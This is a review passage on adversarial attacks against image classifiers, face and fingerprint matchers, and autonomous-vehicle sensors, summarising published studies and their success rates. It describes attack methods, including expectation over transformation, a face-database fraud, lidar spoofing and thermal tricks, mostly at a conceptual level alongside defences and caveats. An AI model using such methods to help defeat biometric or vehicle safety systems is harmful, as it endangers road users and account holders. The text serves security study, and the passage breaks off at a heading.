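RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. Because the set is fixed, developers can't make their results look better by choosing a weak attack. But AutoAttack doesn't adapt to new defences, so a model's true robust accuracy may be lower than the reported figure.

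In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model for each benchmark. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Benchmark and largest change allowed | Robust accuracy | Same model, ordinary images | Best undefended model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
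| CIFAR-10, L₂ norm of 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four records belong to MeanSparse, a method Amini and colleagues published in 2024. No newer model had entered the leaderboard when Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026. The most robust model still misclassifies 38 percent of ImageNet images when an attacker can change each pixel value by less than 2 percent of its range.

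Some of the drop in accuracy on unaltered images comes from comparing different network designs. When Bunzel compared models only with undefended versions of the same design, the average loss was still 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. If an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, the figures in the table imply that the most robust CIFAR-10 model makes fewer errors overall than the undefended one only when more than about 7 percent of inputs are attacks at the 8/255 limit. For ImageNet, the break-even point is about 16 percent.

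The averages also hide large differences between classes. In *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (Nayak, Rawal and colleagues, 2022), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier correctly identified 64.8 percent of attacked images in its most robust class but only 16.4 percent in its weakest. Someone who depends on a car to recognise pedestrians needs the figure for pedestrians, because a good average could hide poor accuracy in that class.

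### Attacks on face matchers

Face matchers have no comparable leaderboard, but a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics tested several defences on the same attacks. The organisers, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, describe it in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (2025). They gave teams photographs altered by ten attack methods, then tested the teams' matchers on a private set of 44,000 evasion attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts. They designed the gradient attacks on ArcFace, a public face model, so these were transfer attacks.

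The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against three of the entries. The winner blurred each image slightly before matching, the runner-up used a second network to restore the image, and the last-placed team used adversarial training. PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM are based on the fast gradient sign method. PI-FGSM concentrates the noise in patches, while SI-FGSM uses gradients from several scaled copies of the image so that the attack transfers better to other models.

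| Attack | Blurring | Image restoration | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: grid of black lines | 71% | 73% | 54% |
| Evasion: corrupted pixel bits | 82% | 99.95% | 95% |
| Evasion: PI-FGSM | 41% | 28% | 41% |
| Evasion: SI-FGSM | 14% | 21% | 41% |
| Impersonation: PI-FGSM | 20% | 14% | 47% |
| Impersonation: SI-FGSM | 6% | 11% | 47% |

The two most successful attacks on the leading entries, a grid of black lines and corrupted pixel bits, were also the crudest. Both visibly damage the photograph, so these results show how well matchers handle bad images more than how well they resist subtle deception. A clerk would notice the damage, but it might go undetected on an unattended upload page.

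Tremoço and colleagues conclude that evasion is generally easier than impersonation. Results for the winner and runner-up support this even without the crude attacks, since PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM succeeded about twice as often at evasion as at impersonation. The adversarially trained entry shows the reverse, but it barely worked even on unaltered photographs, so its failure is poor evidence against adversarial training. When its threshold was set to make the false match and false non-match rates equal on those photographs, both were 39 percent, compared with 4 percent for the winner.

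Commercial matchers are more accurate but still vulnerable. In *AdvBiom*, Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023) trained a network to produce a faint mask to add to a photograph of a face. The network trained against one public matcher, FaceNet, and learned to change its similarity scores while keeping the photograph realistic. The mask mostly alters the eyebrows, eyes and nose. They then tested the altered photographs on other matchers, with each threshold set to accept as a match one in a thousand pairs of different people.

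Evasion succeeded in 99.7 percent of comparisons on FaceNet, 83 percent on one commercial matcher and 61 percent on a second, which ranked among the best in NIST's tests. Impersonation succeeded about 20 percent of the time on both commercial matchers, about 200 times the false match rate. The older methods depended heavily on access to the model. PGD, for example, evaded FaceNet in 99.7 percent of comparisons but the second commercial matcher in only 1.5 percent.

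Huang et al. (2025) report in *AdvFaceGAN* much higher impersonation rates against three face comparison services. At thresholds that accept one stranger in 10,000, their altered photographs matched the target in 79 percent of attempts on Aliyun, 77 percent on Tencent and 90 percent on Face++. One reason is that they trained the attack on several public matchers at once. In a separate test on a public matcher, adding models trained with different loss functions raised the success rate from 69 to 91 percent.

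Huang et al. also used an easier scoring method. They had one photograph per person, so each altered image only had to match the target photograph used to design it. Deb and colleagues required a match to a different photograph of the target. The two sets of figures therefore don't show that commercial matchers became weaker between 2023 and 2025.

Huang et al. considered a fraud in which an employee helps an outsider get through a face-controlled door by submitting an altered photograph of the outsider for the staff database. The system must match the photograph to the employee to accept the upload, and to the outsider to open the door. The photograph met both conditions in 58 to 68 percent of attempts at the same thresholds. Because the outsider shows the door camera their own face, a check for masks or printed photographs would not detect the fraud. But the altered photograph still looks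 like the outsider, so an administrator who knows the employee could stop the fraud by looking at it. Taking staff photographs in person would also prevent it.

### Attacks on fingerprint matchers

Deb and colleagues extended their method to fingerprints. Traditional fingerprint matchers compare minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. The attack shifts these points and bends the print, while a second network checks that the result still looks like a fingerprint. On one set of 2,000 pairs, the attack cut the share of true matches accepted by the commercial matcher VeriFinger from 99 to 56 percent. The rate for Innovatrics, another commercial product, fell from 97 to 41 percent.

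Ordinary pixel attacks had little effect on the same two products, which still accepted at least 92 percent of true matches. The attacks were designed on DeepPrint, a neural network matcher, and cut its acceptance rate from 95 percent to between 30 and 69 percent. This suggests that systems built on explicit minutiae do not share all the weaknesses of neural networks.

It also makes the successful attack less surprising. Minutiae distinguish one finger from another, so moving them changes part of the print's identity, whereas a faint mask on a face leaves the person recognisable. The attack barely changed the scores between different people's prints. It could help someone avoid a match, but there is no sign in these results that it could open another person's account.

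### Why a confidence score is a poor warning

The formula for the scores explains why wrong answers to adversarial images so often come with high confidence. With two classes, the score of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

When z₁ exceeds z₂ by 5, the score is 99.3 percent. If an attack turns a lead of 5 for the right answer into a lead of 5 for the wrong one, the network gives the wrong answer the same score, because the score measures only the size of the lead, which the attacker controls.

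PGD makes matters worse because it maximises the loss, which keeps rising as the correct class's score falls, so it continues altering the image after the answer has changed. Some other attacks search for the smallest change that works and stop just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low. Rejecting every answer with confidence below 90 percent would catch many of those, but an attacker who knew the rule could keep altering the image until confidence passed that threshold.

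Developers can adjust scores so that, on ordinary images, answers with a score of 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time. This does not solve the problem, because the scores can still be wrong on images chosen to deceive the system. Similarity scores have the same weakness. In an example from Huang et al., the outsider's face scored below 15 percent against the employee's real photographs but 70 percent against the altered one. Aliyun's default search threshold was 67.87 percent, so an operator would have seen an ordinary match.

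Nayak and colleagues tried to build a better warning. Their trust score combines two measurements. The first is how far an image lies from the boundary with another class, which they estimate by attacking the image. The second is how much fine detail they can remove before the answer changes. They scale both from 0 to 1, so that higher means safer, and combine them as

T = 2dF / (d + F)

where d is the distance and F the tolerance for lost detail. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a trust score of only 0.18, so one bad sign is enough to lower it. The system sorts images into a trusted and an untrusted group and sends the untrusted ones to a person.

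The combined score worked better than either measurement alone, but not well enough to rely on. On average, it caught about 77 percent of misclassified images. However, only 12 to 18 percent of the images it flagged were actually misclassified when the CIFAR-10 classifiers were ordinarily trained, and about 36 percent when the classifier was adversarially trained. A reviewer who finds that most warnings are false may soon stop reading them carefully.

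Nayak and colleagues also did not test the score against an attacker trying to raise it. The attacker could use coarse changes to push an image well past the boundary, which should give the wrong answer a high score on both measurements. Computing the score also takes time, because the system must attack every incoming image to estimate its distance from the boundary.

A separate detector is faster. The best one in the 2025 face competition missed 0.19 percent of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of clean ones. If attacks were rare, say one login in 10,000, it would flag about 350 real customers for every attacker it caught. Another team's detector wrongly flagged only 0.43 percent of clean images, which at the same attack rate would mean about 47 customers per attacker caught, but it missed 8.7 percent of the attacks.

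Three of the four attack methods in the test were new to the teams, so the detectors had learned to recognise more than known attacks. But Tremoço and colleagues made the altered images without trying to fool the detectors. Many earlier defences also did well until an attacker designed attacks to get past them.

### From an image file to a camera

A camera makes the attacker's task harder than it was in these tests, partly because distant objects fill few pixels. Suppose a car's camera produces images 2,000 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view. A road sign 60 centimetres across then covers about 104 pixels at 10 metres, but only 21 at 50 metres. A fine pattern that misleads the network up close may blur into a plain colour farther away. None of the tests above includes this effect, or changes in light and viewing angle, so we can't use their success rates to estimate how often printed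 stickers or glasses would work.

Tests on recorded images can't show how a driving error develops over time. Some networks turn camera images directly into a planned path, and a tester can attack one by maximising the distance between its path and the correct one. In recorded video, the next frame is the same whatever the network decides. On a road, a small steering error changes what the camera records next, and the car may then correct itself or drift farther from its lane. The same applies to vision-language models that describe a scene in words before choosing an action. Measuring the danger requires a simulator or a test track, where the car's decisions affect what happens next.

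These tests also leave out parts of a complete product. A bank, for example, may limit login attempts, check that the face is live and ask for a password. An attack that fools the matcher in 80 percent of attempts might almost never get into an account if these other checks work, but it might succeed nearly every time if the bank has no other checks and allows unlimited retries.

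## Physical attacks on research models

An attacker who can't edit an image file has to change something in front of the camera. Researchers have done so with printed glasses, stickers, posters, lamps and lasers, mostly against networks they trained or downloaded themselves. Some of these attacks work in a high share of camera frames, but far fewer experiments have measured whether they would make a car do anything dangerous.

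### What an attack has to survive

A printed pattern never reaches the network exactly as its designer drew it. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen. A flat sign seen from the side looks narrower in proportion to the cosine of the viewing angle, so at 60 degrees it appears half as wide. Lighting also varies widely. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked at about 18,000 lux on a sunny day and about 80 lux at night. The camera then adjusts brightness, contrast and colour, and often merges several exposures, before passing the image on. Physical attacks therefore usually need much larger changes than attacks on image files, as Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Outline of Deception*.

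Researchers disagreed at first about whether such attacks could work. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the dispute. Kurakin and colleagues first demonstrated an attack in the real world in 2016. Lu and colleagues reported in 2017 that attacks rarely worked under realistic changes of view, but two other groups soon built attacks that did.

One of those groups, led by Anish Athalye, supplied the method that most later work uses, called expectation over transformation. Instead of looking for a change δ that fools the network in one image, the attacker looks for one that works on average:

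maximise over δ: the average over c of J(R(s + δ, c), y)

R(s + δ, c) is again the image that the camera records of the altered scene under viewing conditions c, and J is the loss for the correct label y. A program draws many random conditions, simulates the image for each, adjusts δ to raise the average loss, and repeats. A fine texture that works only from straight ahead raises the loss in few of the simulated images, so the program replaces it with a coarser one that works from most positions. This is one reason physical attacks tend to be visible blotches rather than faint noise.

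The method depends on an accurate simulation. *DepthVanish* (2025), a study of attacks on depth estimation, found that repeated textures that worked well on image files performed poorly once printed. Simulation can also underestimate an attack. Ma and colleagues' pattern misled one detector, DETR, in 42 percent of simulated images but in 99 percent of frames they filmed outdoors from straight ahead in sunshine.

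### Glasses, masks and infrared cameras

The best-known early experiment on faces used printed eyeglass frames. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked two networks they had trained to name people. One could recognise five celebrities and five people from the researchers' laboratory, and the other could recognise 140 celebrities and three of the researchers. Both reused most of a 39-layer network trained on 2.6 million photographs, and named the right person in about 97 percent of ordinary test photographs.

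The researchers knew the networks' weights. Their program chose frame colours that misled the network across a set of photographs of the wearer, while keeping neighbouring pixels similar and using only colours an ordinary printer could reproduce. Three of the researchers then wore the frames and were photographed in a room without exterior windows, which kept the light steady.

Each wearer evaded recognition in at least 80 percent of photographs. Success at impersonation varied much more between wearers. On the ten-person network, one author passed as the actress Milla Jovovich and another as a male colleague, each in 88 percent of photographs, but the third passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16 percent.

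These results showed that a wearable object could fool face recognition, but three wearers are too few to estimate a general success rate. The task was also easier in one respect than attacking a modern matcher, because a matcher can reject a face that resembles nobody on file, while a network that must choose from ten names will always give one of them unless someone adds a threshold.

Later experiments removed some of these limits. The eyeglass researchers' *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) treats printability and similar requirements as goals in designing an attack. In *Adversarial Mask* (2021), Zolfi and colleagues printed a single pattern on fabric face masks and filmed volunteers with a security camera. The face recognition system identified 3.34 percent of the people wearing that pattern, compared with at least 83.34 percent of people wearing other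 masks. The same pattern worked across wearers, so an attacker would not need to compute a new one for each person.

Many access-control systems light the face with near-infrared light, which people can't see, and photograph it with an infrared camera. These images record only brightness, not colour, and vary less with the surroundings, so some researchers expected them to be harder to attack. In *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), Cohen and Sharif tested this on six recognition models, using accessories designed to fool infrared cameras. At least 96.66 percent of their physical evasion attempts succeeded, even against models with defences. As with the glasses, an evasion attempt succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, so the result doesn't show how easily a stranger could get into a building under an employee's name.

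*Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a nineteenth-century optical illusion instead of optimisation, so the attacker needs no access to the model or to the target person. This kind of attack is closer to holding up a photograph than to an adversarial example. The defences that matter are checks for a live face, which phones and access gates have but the research models above did not.

### Stickers on a stop sign

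Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made road signs the standard example of a physical attack with *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a speed limit sign. In the laboratory, the classifier made this error in 100 percent of images, taken at several angles and from up to about 12 metres away. It made the same error in 84.8 percent of frames filmed from a car approaching the sign at up to about 32 kilometres an hour.

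A person drove that car, and the researchers classified the frames afterwards, so the experiment did not measure how an automated vehicle would behave. They also cropped each frame to the sign before classifying it, whereas a car has to locate the sign with a detector, whose bounding box never fits perfectly.

Lu and colleagues raised this objection within months. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), they ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the altered signs, and both still recognized them as stop signs. They argued that cropping and resizing had removed most of the variation in distance and angle, and that there was not yet any evidence of a pattern that could fool a detector.

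The objection held for the original stickers but not for detectors in general, so the word "currently" in their title was a necessary qualification. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues designed new attacks against a later version of YOLO, which missed the sign in over 85 percent of frames in the laboratory. Outdoors, it missed a stop sign covered by an adversarial poster in 72.5 percent of frames and one with stickers in 63.5 percent.

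Two recent studies have tried to make sign attacks less conspicuous. Ji and colleagues altered only the rim of the sign, reasoning that drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle. They attacked four sign classifiers and report a success rate of 90 percent in the best case. They also photographed printed versions from several distances and angles, but they too tested only recognition, not driving.

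Ma and colleagues use an appearing attack, which creates false traffic signs instead of altering real ones. An image generator produces a picture that resembles graffiti or a logo, but a detector identifies it as a traffic sign. They printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres across and filmed them from 0 to 30 metres away, at different angles and in different light, with a camera set up like those in Baidu's Apollo driving system. The detector detected the false sign in 83.3 percent of frames overall. The rate for a false 5 km/h limit stayed above 96 percent day and night, but the rate for a false stop sign fell from 85.4 percent in sunshine to 47.8 percent at night.

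The false stop sign also misled six detectors that the researchers had not used to design it. Faster R-CNN detected it in every frame. YOLO v4 detected it in 64 percent of frames overall, but in only 17 percent of those taken from 25 to 30 metres away. An older attack by other researchers worked in 98.6 percent of simulated images on the model it was designed for, and in about 20 percent or fewer on the other seven models. So an attacker no longer needs the exact target model to design an attack, at least for research detectors. Ma and colleagues also report success against the sign-recognition systems of two cars on the market.

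The disguise was less effective. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent thought the image contained a real stop sign, and 41 percent thought it was something they might see in daily life. Most drivers would therefore not mistake the poster for a sign, but many would find it odd.

### Attacks on depth, heat, brightness and lidar

A car measures distance as well as recognising objects, and some attacks aim at the measurement. A stereo camera has two lenses a distance B apart. Software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance from how far it has shifted between them:

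Z = fB / d

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels and d the shift. Evenly spaced stripes cause trouble because every stripe looks like its neighbour. If the stripes are P apart and the software matches each one with the next one along, the calculated distance becomes Z × B/(B + P) or Z × B/(B − P), depending on the direction of the mistake. With lenses 30 centimetres apart and stripes 10 centimetres apart, a car 10 metres away would seem to be at 7.5 or 15 metres.

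The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a study of this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made the perception system of the vehicle behind judge part of that surface to be closer than it was. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Manufacturers therefore have a safety reason to fix the weakness, even if nobody ever attacks their vehicles.

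Other groups had already reached similar results with printed patterns. *DepthVanish* found that leaving regular gaps between the repeated textures made them work in print, including against Intel's RealSense depth cameras. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested patches on two depth networks, using a small ground vehicle that carried cameras as high as an SUV's and drove to within 2 metres of the patches.

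Thermal cameras help cars see pedestrians in darkness and fog, but they are vulnerable when they convert temperatures into shades of grey. The simplest conversion assigns 0 to the coldest thing in view and 255 to the hottest. If a scene runs from 10 to 40°C, a pedestrian at 34°C differs from a wall at 26°C by 68 shades. If something at 240°C enters the scene, the same 8 degrees cover only about 9 shades, and the pedestrian nearly disappears. Automotive cameras use more elaborate conversions to prevent this, but *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie et al., 2026) found that these can revert to the simple behaviour when a scene already contains many different temperatures. For at least one outdoor test, the researchers set a camera to behave as it would in such a scene, so its 100% failure rate in that test applies to an unfavourable setting and not to every street.

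They also found that a heat source near the camera during its periodic recalibration leaves a mark on later images. If the source is shaped like a person, detectors keep reporting a pedestrian after the source is gone.

Pulsed light can also disrupt the way a camera merges exposures. To record bright and dark areas together, many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and combine them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). This relies on the light staying the same throughout. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) tested a flashing lamp on eight camera platforms. Compared with steady light of the same brightness, the flashing made half of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames almost black, while several other cameras produced brighter images. A camera without HDR also darkened severely in more than a quarter of frames, so merging exposures isn't the only cause.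 In simulation, the effect was weak by day and dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres.

Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. An echo that returns after one microsecond means an object is about 150 metres away. An attacker can fire laser pulses at the sensor to create false echoes or drown out real ones. Early demonstrations used stationary sensors at close range, so it was unclear whether an attacker could aim well enough at a moving car. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (Sato et al., 2025) showed that this is possible with equipment that tracks the car and aims automatically. The attack removed real objects from the lidar's view, even for newer sensors that vary their pulses to recognise their own echoes.

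The table compares the conditions and results of the tests on vehicles.

| Attack | Sensor tested | Range | Result | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern projected on a vehicle (University of Florida) | Stereo camera | Not reported | Vehicle seemed too close; no rate given | Error large enough to trigger braking |
| Heat beside a pedestrian (Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | Three thermal cameras, three detectors | Approach from 50 m at 40 km/h | Pedestrian missed in 43–100% of images | Not measured |
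| Heat during recalibration (Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | Same cameras and detectors | Heat 0.5–3 m from camera, then a 500 m drive at 40 km/h | False pedestrian in at least 55–92% of images, by camera | Not measured |
| Pulsed light (Domeke and colleagues) | Camera running OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program | 3 m | Traffic cone severely darkened in 23% of frames | Car parked; planned path vanished from the display |
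| Laser pulses (Sato and colleagues) | Lidar on a car at 60 km/h | Up to 110 m | Objects hidden in at least 96% of attempts, until the car was 20 m away | Also tested on a car under the control of driving software |

The lidar result is the most worrying of these because the attack lasted until the car was too close to brake comfortably, though it needed the most elaborate equipment. The pulsed-light test is the weakest evidence of danger on the road because the lamp stood directly in front of a parked car, and the pedestrian and the speed limit sign in the same trials became brighter instead of darker.

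### From a fooled detector to a broken traffic rule

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang et al., 2023) tested whether attacks that succeed in camera frames also lead to dangerous driving. Wang and colleagues took representative published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors and ran them in simulation on a complete driving system, with tracking, planning and control as well as detection. None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign.

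To make a car miss a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the sign hidden from it over nearly the whole approach. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and about 14 metres in an emergency, at 7. If the attack begins to work only at 15 metres, the car has already seen the sign and slowed down. If it works only from 60 to 30 metres, the car can see the sign after that and still stop by braking hard.

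A high success rate per frame doesn't guarantee that a car will miss the sign. As the car approaches from 60 to 14 metres away, a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 100 frames. If an attack fooled the detector in 84.8 percent of them, the detector would still recognise the sign in about 15, and a tracker may need only a few to register it. In practice, the detector's failures tend to cluster at certain distances, so the outcome depends on where those 15 frames fall.

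Wang and colleagues found that researchers had designed the attacks without considering how a car moves and brakes, and had practised on sign sizes that did not match what a camera sees on the way to a junction. With the camera in the earlier example, a 60-centimetre sign grows from 21 pixels across at 50 metres to 104 at 10 metres. If the attacker practises on sizes spread evenly across that range, only about 14 percent of the practice images show the sign from more than 32 metres away. A car at constant speed spends 45 percent of that approach beyond 32 metres, where the decision to brake gently has to be made.

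They then corrected both faults, and the share of runs in which the car broke the rule rose by about 70 percentage points. So the original attacks had failed because of their design, not because the driving system was generally robust. The study supports scepticism about headline success rates for attacks, but it gives manufacturers little reason to think their systems are safe.

Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with appearing attacks. In simulation, cars stopped for their false stop sign in all 10 runs, but in none of the runs with three older attacks. Detectors recognised one of the older signs only within about 15 metres, while the new one worked from 30. Faking a sign is also easier than hiding one, since a few detections may be enough to start braking. A car that stops needlessly risks being hit from behind, while one that misses a stop sign risks a collision at the junction.

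Few experiments judge an attack by whether the whole vehicle fails. *A Taxonomy of System Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, which covers such attacks, draws on 21 papers. The more recent *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tests an object wrapped in a texture that blends it into the background for a stereo camera. It reports missed obstacles and faulty path planning when the depth estimates feed a full perception system. Simulators are also limited, because a simulated camera may leave out the processing that helps or ruins an attack on a real one.

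### Whether combining sensors protects the car

The usual defense against attacks on one sensor is to add other types. A sticker that fools a camera doesn't affect radar, and a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't change the camera's image of a pedestrian. The extra sensors make attacks involving solid obstacles harder, because the attacker must fool different physical measurements at the same time and place.

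How much extra sensors help depends on how the car settles disagreements between them. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool all of them to hide a pedestrian but only one to cause a needless stop. If the car brakes only when all sensors agree, the reverse holds. Under either rule, adding a sensor makes one attack harder and gives the other another possible target. A manufacturer can reduce this tradeoff, for example by having the car slow down while its sensors disagree, but can't remove it.

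Many systems have no such explicit rule, because a network learns how to weigh the sensors. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two networks that combine colour and thermal images, using heat effects they had measured in the laboratory. The colour images stayed clean, but a pedestrian-detection score that runs from 0 to 1 still fell by 0.80 for one network and 0.31 for the other. Human-shaped reflections in the thermal lens produced false pedestrians in up to 98 percent of images for one network and up to 91 percent for the other. Combining the images did help against the marks left by recalibration, which succeeded at most 70 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for thermal images alone.

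The failures stem from the same design choice that makes thermal cameras useful. One of the networks prioritises thermal information on the assumption that the colour image will be poor in the dark. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, warns that when a system relies on its thermal camera at night, fooling that camera alone can determine the result. An attacker can exploit this by waiting until dark.

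A second sensor of the same type offers even less protection if the system needs both to make one measurement. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo camera with only one lens cover damaged, and the damage still corrupted the depth estimate. Different types of sensor can also fail together. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues designed 3D-printed objects whose shape misled cameras and lidar at once. The combined camera-lidar systems tested failed to detect the objects in over 90 percent of cases, and in simulation a car running one of those systems hit the object every time.

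Domeke and colleagues point out that radar and lidar may not recover lane markings, the content of signs or the state of a traffic light. A stored map can include a permanent stop sign, but not a temporary one at roadworks. Extra sensors therefore protect less against attacks on signs than against attacks that hide a pedestrian.

Repairing each sensor also helps. Bhupathiraju and colleagues changed the thermal camera's software to ignore abnormal hot spots, and one detector then found a pedestrian beside the lamp in 96 to 100 percent of frames. Domeke and colleagues' filter discarded the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated cases, although the unoptimised version added about a tenth of a second per image. Both teams tested their repairs against the attack they had designed them for. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* also tested an attacker who redesigned the scratches after the depth network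 had been retrained to resist them. The defences it tested reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

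## Attacks tested on cars on sale

The researchers who put stickers on a stop sign in 2017 attacked a classifier they had trained themselves. They wrote at the time that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars" (Fortune, 2017). Security teams later fooled a few Tesla and Mobileye products, usually with attacks they had developed for that purpose. It was unclear whether the published sign attacks would work across different cars until a group that included several of the researchers behind the 2023 driving simulations tested them.

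### Two successes in 30 combinations

Wang et al. (2024) tested three attacks from earlier papers on four vehicle models, using stop signs and speed limit signs. They presented the results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at NDSS, a computer security conference, in 2025. They drove the cars toward the signs in a car park at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times for each setup. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks, designed on two research models.

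Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 never worked and two worked every time. Both successful combinations involved the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced the attacks.

The gap is a good reason to distrust success rates from research models, but 6.67 percent is an average over four cars, not the risk that any particular driver faces. Two of the attacks worked on every run against the vulnerable car, and no attack worked against the other three.

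### How a memory for signs changes the odds

Wang et al. found one likely reason for the low rate, which is that three of the four cars store the location of a sign once they detect it. The sign stays in memory even if the camera then stops detecting it. This is useful in ordinary traffic, where a lorry may block a sign that the car has already detected.

To hide a sign from a car with this memory, an attacker has to fool the detector at every moment of the approach, because one correct detection is enough for the car to store the sign. To create a false sign, the attacker needs only one wrong detection. Let pᵢ be the probability that the attack fools the detector at moment i. If the moments are independent, the probability that the attack succeeds over n moments is

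Hiding: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Appearing: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose the car has ten chances to detect the sign. A hiding attack that succeeds 90 percent of the time at each chance must succeed all ten times, so its overall probability of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. An appearing attack that succeeds only 10 percent of the time at each chance needs to succeed just once, so its overall probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The hiding attack therefore succeeds nine times as often per image but only about half as often per drive.

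Real camera frames are not independent. If the detector gave the same answer in every frame of an approach, the hiding attack would succeed in 90 percent of drives and the appearing attack in 10 percent. Real cars probably fall between this case and full independence.

A manufacturer can also change the odds by making the car wait for several detections before it stores a sign. With the same ten independent moments, the success rates become:

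| Detections needed to store a sign | Hiding attack (90% at each moment) | Appearing attack (10% at each moment) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |

A car that remembers signs is harder to fool by hiding a real sign, but easier to fool by making a false one appear, than a car that relies only on what it sees at each moment. The size of the difference depends on how readily the car stores a sign. A stricter rule for storing signs protects against false ones but makes the car miss more real ones.

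Memory can't fully explain the low success rate, because the only car the attacks fooled had memory, and they never fooled the car without it. Four cars are too few to separate the effect of memory from the effects of the cars' many other differences. Poor transfer between models is at least as plausible a cause, since some older sign attacks rarely work even on research models other than the one they were designed for.

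### Few runs, low speed and old attacks

Three runs can show that an attack works, but they can easily miss one that works only some of the time. An attack that succeeds in 30 percent of drives has about a 34 percent chance of failing in all three runs, and one that succeeds in half of drives has a one in eight chance. Any single zero in the results could therefore come from an attack that sometimes works. The 28 zeros together are much stronger evidence, because 84 failures without a success would be practically impossible if the attacks typically worked half the time.

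The low speed also affected the result, because it gave the cars in the car park far more chances than usual to detect a real or fake sign. At 8 km/h, a car takes more than 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 400 images. At 50 km/h, the car takes about two seconds and the camera records about 65 images. Other things being equal, the test made hiding attacks look weaker, and appearing attacks look stronger, than they would be on a faster road.

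Wang et al. also considered only black-box attackers who use existing attacks without changing them. A more determined attacker could buy or rent the same model of car, try dozens of patterns on it in private, and keep the ones that work. They could also extract the car's software and design a pattern with full knowledge of it. Either method would probably succeed more often than an attack copied from a paper.

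### A newer attack on two production cars

Ma and colleagues had much more success with the graffiti-like posters that make detectors register signs that aren't there. They tested the posters on two production cars from leading brands, again without access to the cars' software. One of the cars doesn't recognise stop signs, so they mainly used a false 5 km/h speed limit, and they also tested a false "children crossing" sign on another car. They placed the posters directly ahead of the car or to one side and drove past ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays.

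The false signs appeared on the displays in 97 percent of runs. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory had cleared, as Wang et al. had recommended. Otherwise, the car might have displayed a sign stored during the previous run, and the researchers could have counted one success several times.

This result is compatible with the 6.67 percent, because Ma and colleagues tested different cars, used an attack that transfers well, and tried only to create signs, which is the easier task against a car with a memory. But it shows that the low rate reflected the attacks available at the time, so a manufacturer can't assume it will stay low. Ma and colleagues counted an attack as a success when the sign appeared on a screen. They did not measure whether the car would have slowed down, and a car that only displays the limit leaves that decision to the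 driver.

Some obvious defences would also stop a detector from recognising genuine signs. On a research detector, Ma and colleagues tried NutNet, which looks for regions of an image that differ statistically from ordinary scenes. It cut the attack's success rate to 44 percent, but the detector then recognised only 4 percent of genuine signs. NAPGuard, a more cautious filter, kept 97 percent of genuine detections but let the attack succeed 83 percent of the time. The researchers withheld the car brands' names as part of responsible disclosure, so buyers can't use the results to choose a safer car.

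### Stickers that created a lane

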